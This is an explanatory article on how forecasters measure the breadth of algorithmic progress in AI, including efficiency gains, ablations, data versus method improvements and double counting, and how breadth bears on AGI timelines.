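# How forecasters measure the breadth of algorithmic progress and what it implies for AI timelines

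## What a broad algorithmic advance is, and why forecasters ask

Algorithmic progress, which researchers also call software progress, is improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from better methods or data rather than more computing power. The breadth of an advance is the range of tasks it improves. Some advances raise performance on almost everything an AI system does, while others help with a single game or a single kind of exam question. Breadth matters to people who forecast when AI will reach general capability, the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. That work includes a great many tasks, and an advance that improves one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

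### Computing power, training and the performance curve

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which a computer runs the network on many examples and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights to reduce the network's errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. It also estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

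The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of text, pictures or sound, from which it acquires general knowledge. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers adapt the model. They may give it worked examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

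Researchers compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is a set of multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. For pre-training alone, they often use a simpler measure, the loss, which is the network's average error in predicting text it has not seen.

Among models that share a method, benchmark scores tend to rise along a smooth curve as training compute increases. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

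A better algorithm moves this curve to the left because any given score takes less compute. The efficiency gain is the factor by which an advance cuts the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In Amodei's example, an advance with an efficiency gain of 2 lowers the price of a 40% score from $10 million to $5 million, and the price of a 60% score from $100 million to $50 million. Amodei adds that companies usually spend the savings on a better model. A developer who still spends $10 million gets what $20 million would have bought under the old method. On this curve that is a score of about 46%, because doubling compute adds 20 × log₁₀ 2, or about 6 points. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain over a reference method. In this example, it is the number of operations that $20 million would buy. Anson Ho explains in a 2026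 newsletter for Epoch AI that most published estimates have the curve moving by a factor of several each year, though with very wide error bars.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), lists advances that efficiency does not really describe, including the ability to handle images as well as text and the use of outside tools. A model that takes in only text will not learn to read photographs however much compute goes into it, so there is no efficiency ratio to calculate.

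### Breadth, and three properties that resemble it

Amodei's curve is for coding. Translation, chess, contract law and guessing where someone took a photograph each have their own curve, and one advance may shift these curves by quite different factors. Breadth concerns how many of them an advance shifts. Amodei acknowledges this variation when he calls the scaling numbers "a crude average that ignores a lot of details".

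The Transformer is the standard example of a broad advance. Researchers at Google published this network design in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Its central component, the attention mechanism, compares each part of an input with the other parts and gives the most weight to the relevant ones, which helps the network link a pronoun to an earlier noun, for example. The same mechanism can also process other sequences, such as patches cut from an image or the amino acids in a protein. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits the Transformer with significant improvements in language processing, image recognition and speech recognition, and most of the best general-purpose models now use it. Biologists also train Transformers on protein sequences.

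An endgame tablebase, by contrast, is an extremely narrow advance. It is a stored list of the best moves for every chess position with only a few pieces left. A chess program that consults one plays those positions perfectly, but the list is useless for Go or translation. A similarly narrow advance for language models might be an instruction to rule out implausible options before answering, which could raise a model's marks on multiple-choice exams without improving its essays. Before general-purpose models, researchers had reason to treat progress in each field separately. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) excerpts a study that measured it separately in six areas, including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers.

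A narrow system can still rest on a fairly broad method. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played only Go. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a newsletter post, treats AlphaGo as the model case of narrow training that produces far superhuman ability, and contrasts it with today's broad language models. But DeepMind later applied the core of the method, a network that searches ahead and improves by playing against itself, to chess and shogi. A forecaster who judged the method by AlphaGo alone would have underestimated its breadth.

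To distinguish breadth from related properties, let G(t, C) be the efficiency gain from an advance on task t, for a training run in which the older method would use C operations. Breadth depends on how G varies across tasks.

The size of an advance is the value of G. Amodei reports that leading AI companies regularly find efficiency gains of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and occasionally about 10x. These figures don't show how many tasks each gain covers, and averaging across tasks makes it easy to confuse size with breadth. For example, an advance that doubles efficiency on each of ten benchmarks has an average gain of 2x. An advance that multiplies efficiency by 1,000 on one benchmark and leaves the other nine unchanged has almost the same average. This is because the natural average for factors that multiply is the geometric mean, and the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2.0.

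Real cases are less extreme, but a somewhat similar pattern appears with reasoning training, which rewards a language model for working through a problem in steps before it answers. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the early efficiency gain was roughly tenfold on several mathematics and science tests. There was hardly any improvement on GeoBench, where the model must guess a photograph's location.

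Reach across compute scales is how G changes with C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the difference between scale-independent and scale-dependent advances. A scale-independent advance that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP also doubles it at 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas a scale-dependent advance might double it at 10¹⁵ and multiply it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. On the graph, the scale-independent advance shifts the curve sideways, and the scale-dependent one in this example also makes it steeper.

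Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this kind of steepening when they trained small Transformers alongside LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one item at a time. The Transformer's efficiency gain was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Many estimates don't allow for this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers progress from the results of many models on many tests, assumes the same gain at every scale because it had too little data to check.

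However, an advance's reach does not indicate its breadth. Gundlach and colleagues plotted only the loss on web text, so their curves show how the gain grows with compute but not how it varies across tasks. A reinforcement learning method could become more valuable with scale and still help only with mathematics, while a small tweak with a fixed gain of 1.2 might apply to every task.

Concentration is a property of a whole history of advances, the share of total progress that came from a few large ones. Researchers calculate it on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain up to 2023 by extrapolating far beyond the size of their own experiments. On the logarithmic scale, they trace 88% of that gain to two changes: the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a correction to the balance between model size and the amount of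 training data.

Progress can be concentrated in a few discoveries without being broad, and broad without being concentrated. The two are easy to confuse because the Transformer is an example of both. A thousand tweaks worth 1% each would multiply to about a 21,000-fold gain with no concentration at all, and every one of them could help with every task. Nearly all progress in chess programming could, in principle, come from one discovery that no other field can use.

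### What breadth has to do with dates

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which general capability arrives. Many forecasters call that capability artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their definitions differ but usually include breadth. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI, he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Whether such a date is plausible depends partly on how many steps remain, where a step is an advance that a forecaster considers necessary for general capability.

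Perhaps a few broad steps would be enough to reach general capability. One might be a method that lets a model keep learning from experience after training. A step like that would improve many abilities at once, so general capability could come soon and suddenly. A year beforehand, scores on tasks that depend on the missing step might still be poor, and anyone who extrapolated from them would predict too late a date. But needing only a few steps doesn't guarantee an early date, because a single missing idea may take one year or thirty to find.

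If instead each ability needs its own advance, the date depends on how many advances researchers still need, how long each one takes and whether different teams can work on them at once. Twelve advances at two years each would take one team 24 years. Four teams would need six years, and twelve teams only two, provided that no advance has to wait for another. Abilities would probably arrive one after another rather than together, and there would be more warning. Forecasters disagree about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

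Breadth also affects forecasts that project effective compute forward without counting steps. These forecasts rest on the often unstated assumption that efficiency gains measured on current benchmarks also hold for the rest of the work that general capability covers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It found that progress on three of four capability measures had sped up, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models. But those three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be less general than it looks from the headline numbers. A forecaster who projected a date from those measures might be about right for software but years too early for other work.

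How much the breadth of algorithmic advances matters depends on how much of AI progress comes from algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier advances mainly to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its data, compared with 7.5-fold for the algorithmic improvements that developers share. The paper covers a limited set of benchmarks and excludes reasoning models, so its findings are less informative about the most recent gains. It also raises the possibility that frontier progress will slow as it comes to depend more on algorithms. In that case, the breadth of new algorithms would matter more than it has so far.

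No standard measure of breadth exists. Calculating the most obvious one, the share of tasks that an advance improves, would require an agreed list of tasks, which nobody has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the field lacks a widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities and relies on a patchwork of benchmarks. Forethought knows of no clear public proposal for measuring how well a model handles problems unlike those in its training data, which is the part of breadth that forecasters would most like to measure.

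A single overall score is a poor measure of breadth, because a model can lead overall and still trail in one area. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the group's general index and set a record of 170 on its mathematics index, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Forecasters therefore combine several partial measures. They sort advances by the kind of change involved, estimate how much compute each one saves at different scales, count the benchmarks on which scores rise, and test whether a gain carries over to tasks the model wasn't trained for.

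## Sorting advances by kind: learning methods, data, optimization and new abilities

A forecaster can often guess how broad an advance is from the kind of change it makes, before anyone has measured it. The main reason, given in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), is that trained networks generalise badly but learning algorithms generalise very well. For example, AlphaGo plays only Go, but the method behind it can also learn other games. A better way of learning will therefore probably help with many tasks, while better training material for one skill may help only with that skill. Many real advances mix the two, though, and people classify them differently.

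### Five categories of advance

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides advances in language models into five categories: core learning methods, long context windows, optimizations, data, and changes that can't be measured as efficiency gains. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and he wrote the post quickly and revised it heavily after criticism. Some of its numbers are doubtful, but the categories are still useful.

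Core learning methods are the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its weights. For example, a mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so it can store more knowledge without doing more arithmetic per word. Byrnes credits this design with an efficiency gain of 2x or 3x, gives less than 1.5x to five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and allows another 2x for newer tricks. The total since 2018 is less than 10x, excluding the Transformer itself and the correction to the balance between model size and data. There are many newer tricks. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody has shown that learning methods have a ceiling, although Byrnes suspects that researchers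 get close to the best available efficiency quite fast and then need a new paradigm.

A learning method can help some tasks more than others, though its benefit should be broad because nothing in it refers to a particular task. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 language models from scratch, some of them with "Canon layers", a small addition that passes information directly between neighbouring words. With this addition, Transformers with 8 billion weights needed about 30% less training text to match the best plain model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.4x. But accuracy rose by 4 points on BabiLong, which scatters facts through a long text, and by only 0.1 points on a group of reading tests. Allen-Zhu also trained linear models, which replace attention with a memory of fixed size. They matched or beat Transformers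 on standard benchmarks but could not reliably recall a birth year from a few short statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens (words or parts of words).

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Attention stores some numbers for every earlier token, and in the original Transformer this took so much memory that long windows were impractical. A 2019 design called multi-query attention reduced the memory needed but somewhat lowered quality, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. Byrnes considers these advances very important but cannot put a number on them. They should help in many fields when the material is long, such as a large program or a case file, but hardly at all with short questions. On any one task, the benefit stops growing once the window holds everything relevant.

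Optimizations fit a training run to particular hardware. FlashAttention, for example, reorganizes the attention calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data, and it apparently made some training runs three times as fast. The resulting network is much the same, so the saving applies to every task it can do. Efficiency gains measured in FLOP don't include this saving, because it reduces time and money rather than operations. The saving is also limited, since a run that achieves 40% of its chips' theoretical speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast on those chips, unless it switches to less precise numbers, which cannot shrink below one bit. Hans Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, found signs of such a limit in a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. The contest began in 2024 with highly optimized code, and improvements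 of this kind have since made training only about 1.1 times as fast. Nearly all the rest of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations.

Besides image input and tool use, the changes that can't be expressed as efficiency gains include training on human ratings of answers and reasoning training. These changes vary in breadth. Training on human ratings makes a model better at following instructions, which helps with almost any request, while image input makes a new class of tasks possible but may not help with algebra. Amodei describes reasoning training as a great help on "certain select, objectively measurable tasks" such as mathematics and coding competitions, and on reasoning that resembles them. None of these changes has an obvious ceiling, but early gains can be a poor guide to later ones. According to Amodei, in January 2025 raising spending on reasoning training from $100,000 to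 $1 million was enough to produce huge gains, because companies were still at an early stage of scaling it up. A forecaster who extrapolated that pace would probably have overestimated later progress.

Some of these changes do have an efficiency ratio. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a small model with reasoning training can match a larger model without it, at least on tasks that both can attempt. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists an estimate that individual post-training methods usually give efficiency gains of 5x to 30x.

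Data improvements range from filtering web pages to paying experts for worked examples. They also include distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, although the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation provides existing abilities with less compute but does not by itself push the frontier forward. Forethought describes a "human-quality ceiling" for data in general. Filtering and expert demonstrations bring training data closer to the best that people can produce. Going higher is possible but harder, because AI must then construct better examples than any that exist. Whether better data helps across tasks depends on what is in it, which matters a lot if data is behind most of the progress.

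### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that improvements in data account for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Forecasters often use the term for whatever growth in compute does not explain, so it includes gains from data. Millidge's main example compares two open models, Llama 2 and the much later Qwen3. Their architecture and training set-up are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a collection with huge amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3's collection was also bigger, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data quality, and Millidge admits to not presenting very detailed evidence.

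Millidge likens the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores, and to a child whose parents have drilled them for one exam since birth. That child will outscore an equally gifted child who has never been to school, but the score is weak evidence about anything the exam doesn't test.

The case for narrowness is strongest for the newest data. AI companies pay people with doctorates and medical degrees to write questions and worked answers aimed at particular skills. For reinforcement learning, they build environments where a model attempts a task and receives a score. Millidge reports that these often include pixel-perfect copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon. A model that practises on a copy of Airbnb might learn to use websites in general, or it might learn only Airbnb's layout. If it learns only the layout, every new site needs its own environment, and the work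 needed to reach general capability grows with the number of tasks. The amount of effort moved Millidge towards somewhat longer timelines, since a system with the core learning ability of an AGI should not need it.

But a lot of data work isn't aimed at any one skill. Developers made FineWeb-Edu, for example, by selecting educational pages from the web, and a model that reads better explanations of many subjects could well improve at all of them. Some evidence supports this. The *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open project for training small language models, tracks how long it takes to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on an average of 22 benchmarks. In March 2026 a change of dataset alone cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Allen-Zhu cites a comparison by Nvidia in which models trained on Nvidia's own dataset scored 7 points higher, averaged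 over ten tasks, than models of the same size and budget trained on FineWeb-Edu. Canon layers added 0.8 points at that size, on a slightly different average.

Millidge proposed measuring data's share of progress directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) ran a similar experiment. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, the newer data improved efficiency 12.0x and the newer recipes 3.7x. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain.

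This supports Millidge's view of the size of the data gain, at least for very small models. Training Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text too. They also argue that measuring efficiency understates the value of the newer recipes, whose main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible.

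Patel and Han's most telling result on breadth is a surprising one: The Pile, a deliberately varied dataset that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than plain web text from 2019. They think such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English prose. The Pile might have done better than the web text on a benchmark of patent law or programming. A varied dataset can therefore score poorly on ten fairly similar tests, and a dataset that improves results on all ten may be less broad than it seems.

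Data and learning methods are also hard to separate. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo that used no human games, generated its training games by playing against itself. A commenter on Byrnes's post would count this as purely algorithmic progress, because the algorithm made the data. Practice environments are similarly hard to classify, since they would be useless without a working reinforcement learning method.

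### The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes tries the categories out on a well-documented case. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy, in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, described a nanochat model that beat GPT-2's average on the same 22 benchmarks after three hours of training, at a cost of $73. Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data for this roughly 600-fold fall, without dividing the credit. Byrnes suggests 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning methods, 2.5x from optimizations and 8x from data:

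6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600

Only the hardware figure is based on a measured trend. Epoch AI estimates that operations per dollar grow by 30% a year, which compounds to about 6x over seven years. The other three figures are guesses, and their product has to be about 100 to match the total.

The benchmarks in this case test reasoning and knowledge, and nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, whereas GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Suppose that the educational text does nothing for some other task, such as writing casual dialogue. The software gain on that task is then 5 × 2.5, or 12.5x, instead of 100x. Over seven years, this is the difference between 1.4x and 1.9x a year. Moving a factor of 2 between learning methods and data, which the evidence easily allows, changes the picture again:

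| Learning methods | Data | Data's share of the software gain (log scale) | Software gain on a task the new data does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 16x | 60% | about 6x |
| 5x (Byrnes's guess) | 8x | 45% | 12.5x |
| 10x | 4x | 30% | 25x |

Karpathy's $73 figure fits all three rows equally well. If the better text helps with every task, the software gain is 100x on every task, and the split doesn't matter for breadth.

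Gundlach gets a different split using an earlier replication, in which Karpathy matched GPT-2 in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributes about 10x of the fall in cost to hardware, about 3x to data and how developers used it, and a little over 2x to software that does the same arithmetic faster. If hardware also accounts for 10x of nanochat's 600-fold fall, all the software categories together account for only 60x.

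Gundlach also questions what should count as data progress. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, while the replications went through a larger collection once. Avoiding that repetition is an improvement in training method rather than in the text itself. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone was worth 2x to 4x, and is more willing to believe that data explains most progress on specialised benchmarks, such as the advanced mathematics of FrontierMath. These numbers are rough too, because OpenAI published so little about GPT-2's training that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

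Multiplying the categories together also assumes that each gain keeps its full size when the others are present. In Patel and Han's runs, the separate figures for data and recipes multiply to about 44x. But when they compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 recipe and data, the gain was 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. The separate gains seem to overlap, so a forecaster who multiplies them would count some of the progress twice.

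### Double counting and the figure of 4x a year

Hardware and algorithms can overlap in a similar way. Amodei calls an efficiency gain a "compute multiplier" and guesses that the performance curve now shifts by about 4x a year. Seven years at that rate would come to 4⁷, or about 16,000x. Byrnes cannot reconcile that total with less than 10x from learning methods, and suspects that Amodei's figure includes gains also counted as hardware progress.

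In one of Byrnes's examples, a company buys more chips for a training run. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves, falls from 60% to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%, which makes the run 1.5 times as fast, and the company might well record a 1.5x algorithmic gain. But if the company tripled its chips, it now performs only three times as many operations per second as before the purchase, so multiplying 3x for compute by 1.5x for algorithms overstates the increase as 4.5x. In another example, engineers adapt the training method to a new chip that can work with less precise numbers. This cuts the price by a factor of 1.3, but an outsider has already counted that saving as part of the chip's better performance per dollar.

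Amodei's estimate of 4x a year could be read as including hardware gains. He counts ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware among the innovations, and adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. He then cites a 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year, notes that it leaves out efficiency and hardware, and guesses that the rate is now 4x. If the 4x includes hardware that improves by 1.3x a year, the rest is about 3.1x. A forecaster who multiplied the full 4x by the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, which already reflects better chips, would then count the hardware gains twice. Effective compute would seem to grow 20x a year instead of about 15x, and after five years the forecast would be nearly four times too high.

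Some readers objected to Byrnes's interpretation, pointing out that Amodei gives 4x as the current rate and says that progress has probably sped up. If the yearly rate had climbed steadily from 1.68x to 4x over seven years, the total would be about 800x, far below 16,000x. Byrnes replies that Amodei must mean at least 3,000x, since three of the "very large" 10x multipliers would already make 1,000x. But Amodei says only that these come along "every once in a while", and three is Byrnes's own assumption.

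Another objection is that the first version of the post credited optimization with too large a gain, up to 20x. A reader's reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* (2026), lists the utilization that developers have reported for large training runs: 30% in 2019, 55% in one 2024 run and 39% in a 2025 run. These figures leave room for a gain of less than 2x. Byrnes accepted the data and now describes much of this work as running to stay in place, which fits the double-counting explanation quite well. The same reply names more than a dozen methods that Byrnes's main source had not tested. One of them, a newer procedure for adjusting weights called Muon, is worth about 2x by the commenter's estimate. Gundlach answered that these methods fall outside the paper's period, which ends in 2023. So part of Amodei's 4x may be real progress in learning methods that Byrnes has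 undercounted.

The multipliers may also include improvements in data. One commenter had assumed they do, because developers use algorithms to filter their datasets. Byrnes doubts it because of how Amodei writes. If the commenter is right, the figure of 4x a year could be accurate with little or no double counting, but a forecaster would still need to find out how much of it came from data aimed at particular skills.

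## Measuring how much compute an advance saves, and at what scale

Knowing what kind of change an advance involves gives a forecaster only a rough idea of how much compute it saves. Researchers estimate the savings by retraining a modern model with a component removed, tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed score from year to year, or fitting a statistical model to data on many finished systems. The results differ widely. In the pre-training estimates that Anson Ho collected for Epoch AI, the error bars range from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

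### Removing one component and retraining

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it mattered. To measure an efficiency gain this way, researchers train the modern model and record how its loss falls as compute increases. They then swap one component for its predecessor, retune the settings, train again, and pick a loss that both versions reach. If the modern version reaches that loss with 1.00 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the older one needs 1.17 × 10¹⁵, the newer component gives a 1.17x efficiency gain.

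Gundlach and colleagues happened to find the same figure for SwiGLU, a newer formula for the artificial neurons in a Transformer. They used a network with 3.6 million weights and compared versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached. Rotary encoding, a newer way of marking each token's position in the text, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Changes to the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range cut it by a factor of 1.87. Newer schedules for shrinking the weight adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%.

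An ablation changes only one thing, so it comes closer than the other methods to showing what caused a gain. But the result depends on how well the researchers tune the older version. Stochastic gradient descent, an old procedure for adjusting weights, long seemed inherently worse for Transformers than Adam, a newer one. Gundlach and colleagues reduced the gap to 1.67x by using small batches of text and settings recommended in a 2025 paper. Teams' estimates of the gain from rotary encoding range from 1.1x to 1.7x. Papers that introduce a component also tend to report a larger gain than later papers that test it.

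Forecasters also can't multiply together gains that were measured one component at a time. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of a modern Transformer at once to approximate the 2017 original. The separate gains multiply to 3.55x, but the modern version was only 1.33x as efficient. Between an LSTM and the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Swapping one component at a time counts the harm from that mismatch as part of the new component's benefit.

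Ablations on large models are expensive, so researchers mainly run them on small ones, where some advances show little benefit. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three changes that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. One of them, FlashAttention, saves time rather than operations, so part of the 3.5x may not be a reduction in FLOP. Multi-query attention, which mainly helps large models, gave no training gain. Josephson estimates gains of 10x to 50x or more from advances that need a lot of compute, mostly the Transformer and its derivatives. Those figures come from the literature because the team didn't run tests at several scales.

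Both teams measured loss, which leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses this limitation alongside the company's own loss records. According to ITBear's *Anthropic公开预训练损失曲线 三款内部模型数据亮相* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, three successive Claude Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 had the same pre-training loss, while their scores on a general capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. The evaluation group METR found the opposite mismatch at OpenAI, where pre-training loss has fallen roughly 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, without a comparable speed-up on a capability index.

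### Tracking the least compute that reaches a fixed score

Ho calls the next method "lines on a graph". A researcher picks a score on some benchmark and lists the models that reached it, with their release dates and estimated training compute. The researcher keeps only the models that needed less compute than any earlier model on the list, then plots their compute against time on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line through these points is the rate of progress.

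In an early example from image recognition, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, with 44 times less compute. This is a gain of about 1.7x a year (44^(1/7)), in line with the 2020 figure of 1.68x that Amodei cites.

The method is attractive mainly because it assumes very little about how compute and capability are related, but its main problem is a shortage of data. Developers often don't disclose training compute, and a benchmark that was hard two years ago may now be too easy to distinguish between models. A line through three or four points can have almost any slope, and Ho mentions one that implied progress of 30,000x a year. He treats such results as outliers and looks at the median across many lines.

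Comparing models trained with similar compute avoids some of this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU. Other GPT models without reasoning training show how MMLU scores rise with compute under older methods. Researchers can use that curve to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. The estimate implies that compute efficiency improved 2x to 5x a year.

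Any rate obtained in this way is specific to the benchmark used, and training on similar questions can raise a score faster than the underlying ability. Ho thinks this should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because models do generalise to some extent. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score also means comparing smaller and smaller training runs as methods improve. If an advance saves more compute in large runs, measuring it at a low score will miss most of its benefit.

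### Fitting a statistical model

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho wrote with colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around the problem of short-lived benchmarks by combining 38 of them into a single capability score for each model. It then relates that score, C, to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. A higher b means that a model gets further with the same compute. Suppose that b rises by Δb over a year. A developer reaches some level C with F₀ operations using last year's methods, and with F₁ operations using this year's. Since C is the same in both cases,

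k ln F₀ + b = k ln F₁ + b + Δb

ln(F₀ / F₁) = Δb / k

F₀ / F₁ = exp(Δb / k)

The left-hand side of the last line is the annual efficiency gain.

The paper estimates k from models that differ in compute but not in method. Developers have been improving their methods and buying more compute at the same time, so the two effects would otherwise be hard to separate. Three families of Meta's Llama models met this condition, with four models in each. Within a family, k is the slope of capability against log compute. Given k, b for any other model is its capability minus k ln F. The paper then measures how fast b has risen among the models that were the most capable at release. It leaves out distilled models because their training compute excludes the teacher's.

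| Family used to estimate k | k | Δb per year | Annual efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

The top row's inputs reproduce its 5x estimate, since 0.30 / 0.18 is 1.67 and exp(1.67) is about 5.3. The bottom row's rounded inputs give 28x instead of 20x because the exponential magnifies even small rounding errors in k. It also magnifies real uncertainty about k. A low k implies that extra compute did little for capability, so the equation attributes most of the observed progress to software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does not explain the low k of Llama 3.1 and treats that row with some suspicion, but keeps it for lack of a strong reason to drop it.

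Averaging across the families gives k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, or about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. A second estimate in the paper is based on the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their size, instead of the most capable ones. Its central value is higher, at 9x a year, with a range from 3x to 40x.

The equation has one k and one Δb, so it allows only one efficiency gain for everything a model does. If each task t has its own values, the gain on that task is exp(Δb_t / k_t), and a single rate is correct for every task only if this ratio is the same for all of them. For example, if k is 0.18 for both mathematics and translation, but a year's advances raise b by 0.50 in mathematics and 0.10 in translation, the true gain is 16x in mathematics and 1.7x in translation. The average increase in b is 0.30, as in the Llama row, and the formula gives 5.3x. A forecaster who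 applied 5.3x to both tasks would have the right average Δb but would underestimate the gain in mathematics and overestimate the gain in translation, each by a factor of about three.

### Comparing the published rates

In 2024, before the capability index, Ho and a different group of colleagues used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8x a year, or about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. The later central estimate of 6x a year is higher, but its interval easily includes 2.8x. The two estimates also measure different things, since benchmark scores reflect some of the post-training that loss leaves out.

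Parker Whitfill raised a serious objection to the 2024 estimate in a 2025 note on selection bias. The estimate was based on the assumption that software quality depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. But some laboratories have much better algorithms and data than others, and these differences may be correlated with how much compute they use.

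Differences in software between laboratories can distort the estimate in either direction. On Amodei's illustrative curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. In an invented example, laboratory A trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and in the same year laboratory B uses 10²⁵ FLOP and software that is three times as efficient. B has 30 times A's effective compute, so it scores 29.5 points higher. An analyst who assumes equal software will attribute all 29.5 points to the tenfold increase in compute. If scores at fixed compute then rise by 10 points over the next year, the true efficiency gain is 10^(10/20), or 3.2x, but the analyst gets 10^(10/29.5), or 2.2x. If A's software is instead three times as efficient as B's, perhaps because A has to economise on compute, B's lead shrinks to 10.5 points and the analyst's estimate rises to 9x.

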